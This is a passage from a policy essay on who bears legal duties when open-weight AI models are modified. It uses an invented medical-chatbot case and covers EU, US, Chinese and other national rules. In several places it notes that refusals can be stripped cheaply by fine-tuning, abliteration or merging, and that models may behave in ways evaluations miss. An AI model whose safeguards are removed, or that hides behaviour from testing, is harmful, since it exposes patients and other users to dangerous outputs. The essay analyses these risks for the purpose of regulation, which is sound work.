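which is 120,000 times below the threshold. The number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so it cancels out, and the rule comes down to tokens. The start-up would become a provider only if it trained the model on more than 12 trillion of them.

| Further training of the 8-billion-parameter model | Operations | Distance below the threshold |
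|---|---|---|
| 100 examples of 500 tokens each | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 240 million times |
| 100 million tokens, as in the invented case | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 120,000 times |
| 300 million tokens | 1.44 × 10¹⁹ | 40,000 times |
| 12 trillion tokens | 5.76 × 10²³ | At the threshold |

The first row shows roughly the amount of harmless training that made Llama 3.1 answer most harmful requests. The third shows the amount O'Brien and colleagues used in trying to restore dangerous biological knowledge to their filtered models. Both are far below the threshold. Abliteration and merging need no training at all, so they hardly count as modifications on this measure.

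Reaching the threshold would cost about $860,000 at the speed and $2 hourly price assumed earlier for an H100 chip, while removing the refusals from a model of this size has cost less than 50 cents.

A modifier who does not know and cannot estimate how much computation the original model took uses a fixed threshold, which is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it does not. For the model in the example, the fixed threshold is about 700 billion tokens instead of 12 trillion. That is still almost 7,000 times as many as the start-up used.

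Compute is a poor measure of how much a modification affects safety. Teaching a model Luganda or tax law could take far more compute than the start-up used without making the model any more dangerous. And because the threshold is a fraction of the original compute, the longer the original developer trained its model, the more a modifier can do without becoming a provider, even though refusals don't become proportionally harder to remove.

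The Commission chose a relative compute threshold because a modifier can calculate compute before starting, without running any safety tests, and because a relative threshold treats people who adapt large and small models alike. A high threshold also protects small teams. Sunbird's collection of Ugandan texts had about 750 million characters. Even if every character were a separate token, one pass through the collection would use only 1/16,000 of a threshold of 12 trillion tokens. The Commission concedes that few modifications now meet its criterion and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. Companies that put a published model through months of reinforcement learning may be the first to reach the threshold.

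Lowering the threshold would not by itself make modified models much safer. A modifier that becomes the provider of an ordinary model has to document its own changes, follow a copyright policy and summarise the data it added, but it does not have to check whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Only the rules on systemic risk require safety testing, and these apply in full to anyone who modifies a systemic-risk model beyond the threshold.

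When a modification falls below the threshold, the original developer keeps the duty to manage systemic risk. The Commission justifies shifting that duty for larger modifications by saying that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such extensive changes will affect the risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller changes. Since people have removed the refusals from popular models for years, a developer that assessed only the unmodified version of a systemic-risk model would have a hard time defending its assessment. The developer's duty is probably the most useful thing the Act offers against the removal of refusals, though it puts no duty on the person who removes them.

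The one-third rule also comes from guidelines that do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission could argue that stripping a model's safeguards significantly changes its systemic risk, however little compute the change took. But the Commission's own FAQ describes modifiers as becoming providers specifically when they pass the one-third threshold, so a modifier who stayed below it would have a good defence.

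### Duties for the finished product

The Act has separate rules for AI systems, such as the chatbot the clinic built around the model. It exempts systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, fall under one of the Act's bans or have to meet its transparency rules. A chatbot that recommends doses to patients would probably count as a medical device and therefore as high-risk.

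In that case, the German clinic would be both the chatbot's provider and its deployer. As the provider, because it put the chatbot into service under its own name, it would have to show that the chatbot met the Act's safety requirements. As the deployer, it would have to assign competent people to oversee the chatbot, monitor how it worked, keep its logs for at least six months and stop using it if it appeared dangerous.

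The clinic could not easily have avoided this by buying a finished product. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on one, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. A clinic that bought a general wellness chatbot and used it to set doses would become a provider for the third reason. The seller would then have to help with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly said that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system.

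Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any AI model inside it. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. If regulators read this literally, every company that builds a medical product on Qwen needs an agreement with Alibaba, which does not know who most of its users are. Perhaps the licence that comes with the download would count as that agreement.

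The American host does not clearly fit any of the roles the Act lists, which are providers, deployers, importers, distributors, product manufacturers and authorised representatives. A host that only runs somebody else's weights might count as a distributor if it offers a system and not just a model. This gap is important because hosts can filter and monitor what a model produces.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which EUR-Lex lists as in force. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the law postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and policing to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. Until then, the German clinic would mainly have to follow the existing rules on medical devices.

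The same law added a ban that took effect sooner, on 2 December 2026. It prohibits placing on the EU market any AI system for making child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images of identifiable people. The ban also covers systems that lack reasonable safety measures to prevent this, and it applies to open-source systems. The evidence against open models is strongest for this kind of misuse. It is less clear what counts as a reasonable measure in an image generator whose users can switch the measures off, or whether the ban covers a file of weights that nobody has yet built into a system.

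### Compensation in the European Union

The AI Act lets regulators fine companies, but an injured patient needs other laws to get compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof that they were careless. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The text reproduced by Lexaris treats software as a product and the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The definition of a manufacturer quoted by DataGuidance also includes anyone who makes a product for their own use or puts their name on one. The German clinic would very likely meet that definition.

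Under the directive, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures people, but not if it only loses their money (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026).

The patient could also try to claim from companies further up the supply chain. The maker of a defective component is liable if the component caused the product's defect, and a model is arguably a component. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative may have to pay, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. But the directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who publishes a derivative is exempt. The Indian start-up might not be exempt if it gave the model away to attract customers. Alibaba could reply that its model was sound when released and that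 the fine-tuning caused the defect.

Outside the directive, the patient would usually have to prove that somebody was at fault. That is difficult when the evidence is in the training records of a start-up in another country. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talked with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the resulting gaps, including the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies that contribute to one AI product.

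*Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the parliament's centrist parties disagree about whether to bring such rules back. A Green member who supports them argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The comparison works well for a finished chatbot but less well for a modified open model, because the charger's manufacturer doesn't publish the design and invite others to modify it.

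### The United States

American policy on open models has focused more on where a model comes from than on who modified it. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models. It did not restrict published weights, and the Trump administration rescinded it two days before it took effect. Cheung and Wang wrote in August 2026 that the government had no legal tool for controlling published weights. By then the discussion in Washington had turned to banning open models from particular countries or requiring labels that show their origin.

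In November, Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The story, which AsiaOne ran as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), describes the plan as a way to discourage reliance on such models without new restrictions. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support or would lead to a formal rule.

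Such a rule would be hard to write, as the companies in the story show. Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer-service agent, but only through approved American hosts. Anysphere built its coding model Composer 2 on a version of Kimi. Thomson Reuters, the Canadian owner of Reuters, runs a Qwen model on its own servers after what a spokesperson called substantial retraining for safety, accuracy and neutrality. With a plain label, customers couldn't distinguish that retrained model from an untouched copy of Qwen, or learn that a company was using an American model with its refusals removed.

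On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open models. They found that such use was already widespread but hard to track. They attributed this adoption to low prices, easy customisation and the lack of a competitive American alternative. They also warned that models can behave in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

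The committees' chairmen compared the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen argued that a model is harder to remove, because people can adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without revealing where it came from. The scarcity of ancestry records on Hugging Face supports this point. The chairmen also wrote that anyone could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

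*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes the report's 12 recommendations, which include an American open-weight programme, a standard for where models come from, systematic testing of Chinese models, and an AI bill of materials (a list of the models inside a product). The committees would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Because a committee report is not law, these proposals bind no one unless Congress or the government acts on them.

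Of the recommendations, the bill of materials would help most with modified models. If the American host in the invented case had been required to publish one, the Kenyan clinic could have learned that its model was a fine-tuned version of Qwen and that Alibaba's tests might no longer apply. It would be more useful if it also recorded each modification and the tests that followed. Restrictions on federal contractors would not help the clinic. The disclosure plan would help only if its final version covered hosts as well as companies like Airbnb.

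Each state's ordinary negligence and product liability law, rather than any of these measures, mostly determines who compensates an injured person. A patient who sued the American host would have to persuade a court that a company running other people's models should have tested or filtered this one. The host would answer that the clinic chose the model and knew what it was for.

### China

China's existing rules apply mainly to services inside the country. Webster calls the rules for generative AI hosted there unusually well developed, especially on political censorship and monitoring. They make a Chinese host or deployer answerable to the state, but someone who modifies a model in India can ignore them.

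The newer ideas concern which models a developer may publish. They range from a scholar's suggestion to a government draft, and commentators sometimes fail to distinguish between them.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Duties for public AI services inside China | In force |
| Export controls on some AI hacking tools | Government draft, October 2026 |
| Limits on releasing the most advanced models | Ministry of Commerce talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu |
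| Three tiers of control over open releases | Proposal by a law professor |
| List of models that nobody may publish | Proposal by a researcher |

Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed the three tiers in May 2026, at a meeting convened by the Supreme People's Court. Developers would register basic, general-purpose models with the authorities and could then publish them. Advanced models would need a security assessment and would be subject to export controls. Developers would in principle keep models that bear on national security closed, or share them only within a strictly controlled group. By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining similar ideas to the general public.

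Another researcher, Huang Li, would bar developers from publishing a model if people could use it to work out how to make biological or chemical weapons, or could use its published parameters to find weaknesses in computer systems. Cheung and Wang stressed in August that the tiered scheme had not entered legislation. At the ministry's talks with developers, officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

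The October draft is closer to becoming law than either scholar's scheme, but it is narrower. Its final wording will matter for general-purpose models that are good at exploiting software flaws, such as Moonshot's K3.1 Pro. A rule limited to purpose-built hacking tools would not cover K3.1 Pro, but a rule covering every model with this ability would stop many ordinary releases.

Even without a law, Chinese developers are not free to publish whatever they like. Webster thinks the government could certainly stop a release, by legal or other means, and concludes that officials did not consider the risk of K3 unacceptable. Webster thinks they will probably step in only when a danger that they cannot reduce in other ways outweighs the economic and diplomatic benefits. Even then, they might order developers to filter training data or strengthen refusals. Webster also notes that officials may think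 they have time because they expect the most serious surprises to happen first with the more advanced American models.

All the proposals apply before a developer releases a model, which is the right time to address some dangers. But the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model in the hypothetical case would presumably fall into Chen's lowest tier, so Alibaba could publish it after registration. None of the proposals requires anyone to check what a foreign modifier does next, so they would not help the Kenyan patient.

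A tiered scheme would also have to account for modification when assigning models to tiers. If officials tested only the developer's version, with its refusals intact, they could put a model with dangerous knowledge in too low a tier. OpenAI's approach of testing the worst version an attacker could produce would be a better way to choose the tier.

### Countries that adopt the models

Countries that mainly import and adapt models have less influence over the original developers, so their laws tend to regulate the companies that offer the product locally. Vietnam's general AI law, passed in December 2025, took effect in March 2026. Like the EU's AI law, it distinguishes developers, providers and deployers and reserves the heaviest duties for high-risk systems. If such a system causes harm even though its deployer followed the rules, the deployer compensates the victim first and can then try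 to recover the money from the provider or developer.

This is good for victims, who need only find the company they dealt with. It is harder on deployers of free models, because the Apache 2.0 and MIT licences both disclaim liability. A Vietnamese clinic that downloaded a derivative under either licence and had to compensate a patient would have little chance of recovering the money from the modifier. The prospect of paying alone might lead the clinic to test the model more carefully, or to choose a closed model from a supplier that accepts some of the risk in a contract.

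The Indian government's AI governance guidelines of November 2025, which are not binding, advised relying on existing laws for now rather than passing a separate AI law. They favoured dividing liability according to what each party did, how risky the activity was and whether the party took proper care. By that standard, the start-up in the invented case would bear much of the blame, since it trained the model on medical text and published it without retesting it. But the guidelines give patients no right to compensation, so an Indian court could reach that result only through existing law.

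Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house. Separately, the country's Consumer Defence Code of 1990 makes suppliers of defective products and services liable to consumers without proof of fault. A clinic in São Paulo that offered the chatbot to its patients could therefore be liable under the Code. Older laws like this can cover AI products fairly well because liability depends on whether the service was safe, not on how it was built.

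In Kenya, where the clinic is, the Data Protection Act of 2019 regulates how organisations use personal data and can apply to foreign companies that process the data of people in the country. The clinic could breach the Act by sending patients' medical details to the American host without a proper basis. The Act does not cover the accuracy of the chatbot's advice, so the patient would probably sue the clinic for negligence over that, arguing that a careful clinic would have tested a medical chatbot before offering it to patients.

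That claim is reasonable, and it could lead to fair compensation if the clinic has insurance. But it puts the burden on the party least able to examine the model. The clinic did not see the Indian start-up's training data and may not have known that fine-tuning on harmless text can weaken a model's safeguards. The start-up could have run a refusal test in an afternoon. The clinic would also have trouble passing on the cost, because it would have to sue in India or the United States, or get a court there to enforce a Kenyan judgment.

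Lawmakers in adopting countries could make this fairer without waiting for China or the United States. They could require anyone who offers a high-risk AI product locally to keep a record of the model's ancestry and the tests run since its last modification. Deployers would then ask their hosts for this record, and the hosts would ask the modifiers. Public hospitals and ministries could require the same record when they buy AI products, without a new law. Small teams would need help with the testing.

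### Modifiers beyond the law's reach

Everyone in the invented case can be identified and located, but the law is much weaker when a modifier is anonymous or a user means to do harm. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China, powered by a DeepSeek model.

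The attacker broke the law, whatever model was involved, and the police can prosecute if they find out who it was. Anyone else's responsibility for the attack is far less certain. The tool's makers could argue that security testers use it lawfully, and DeepSeek could argue that it published a general-purpose model. South Korean regulators have little power over either, but they can require banks to improve their defences, whether the next attacker uses a Chinese model, an American model or no model.
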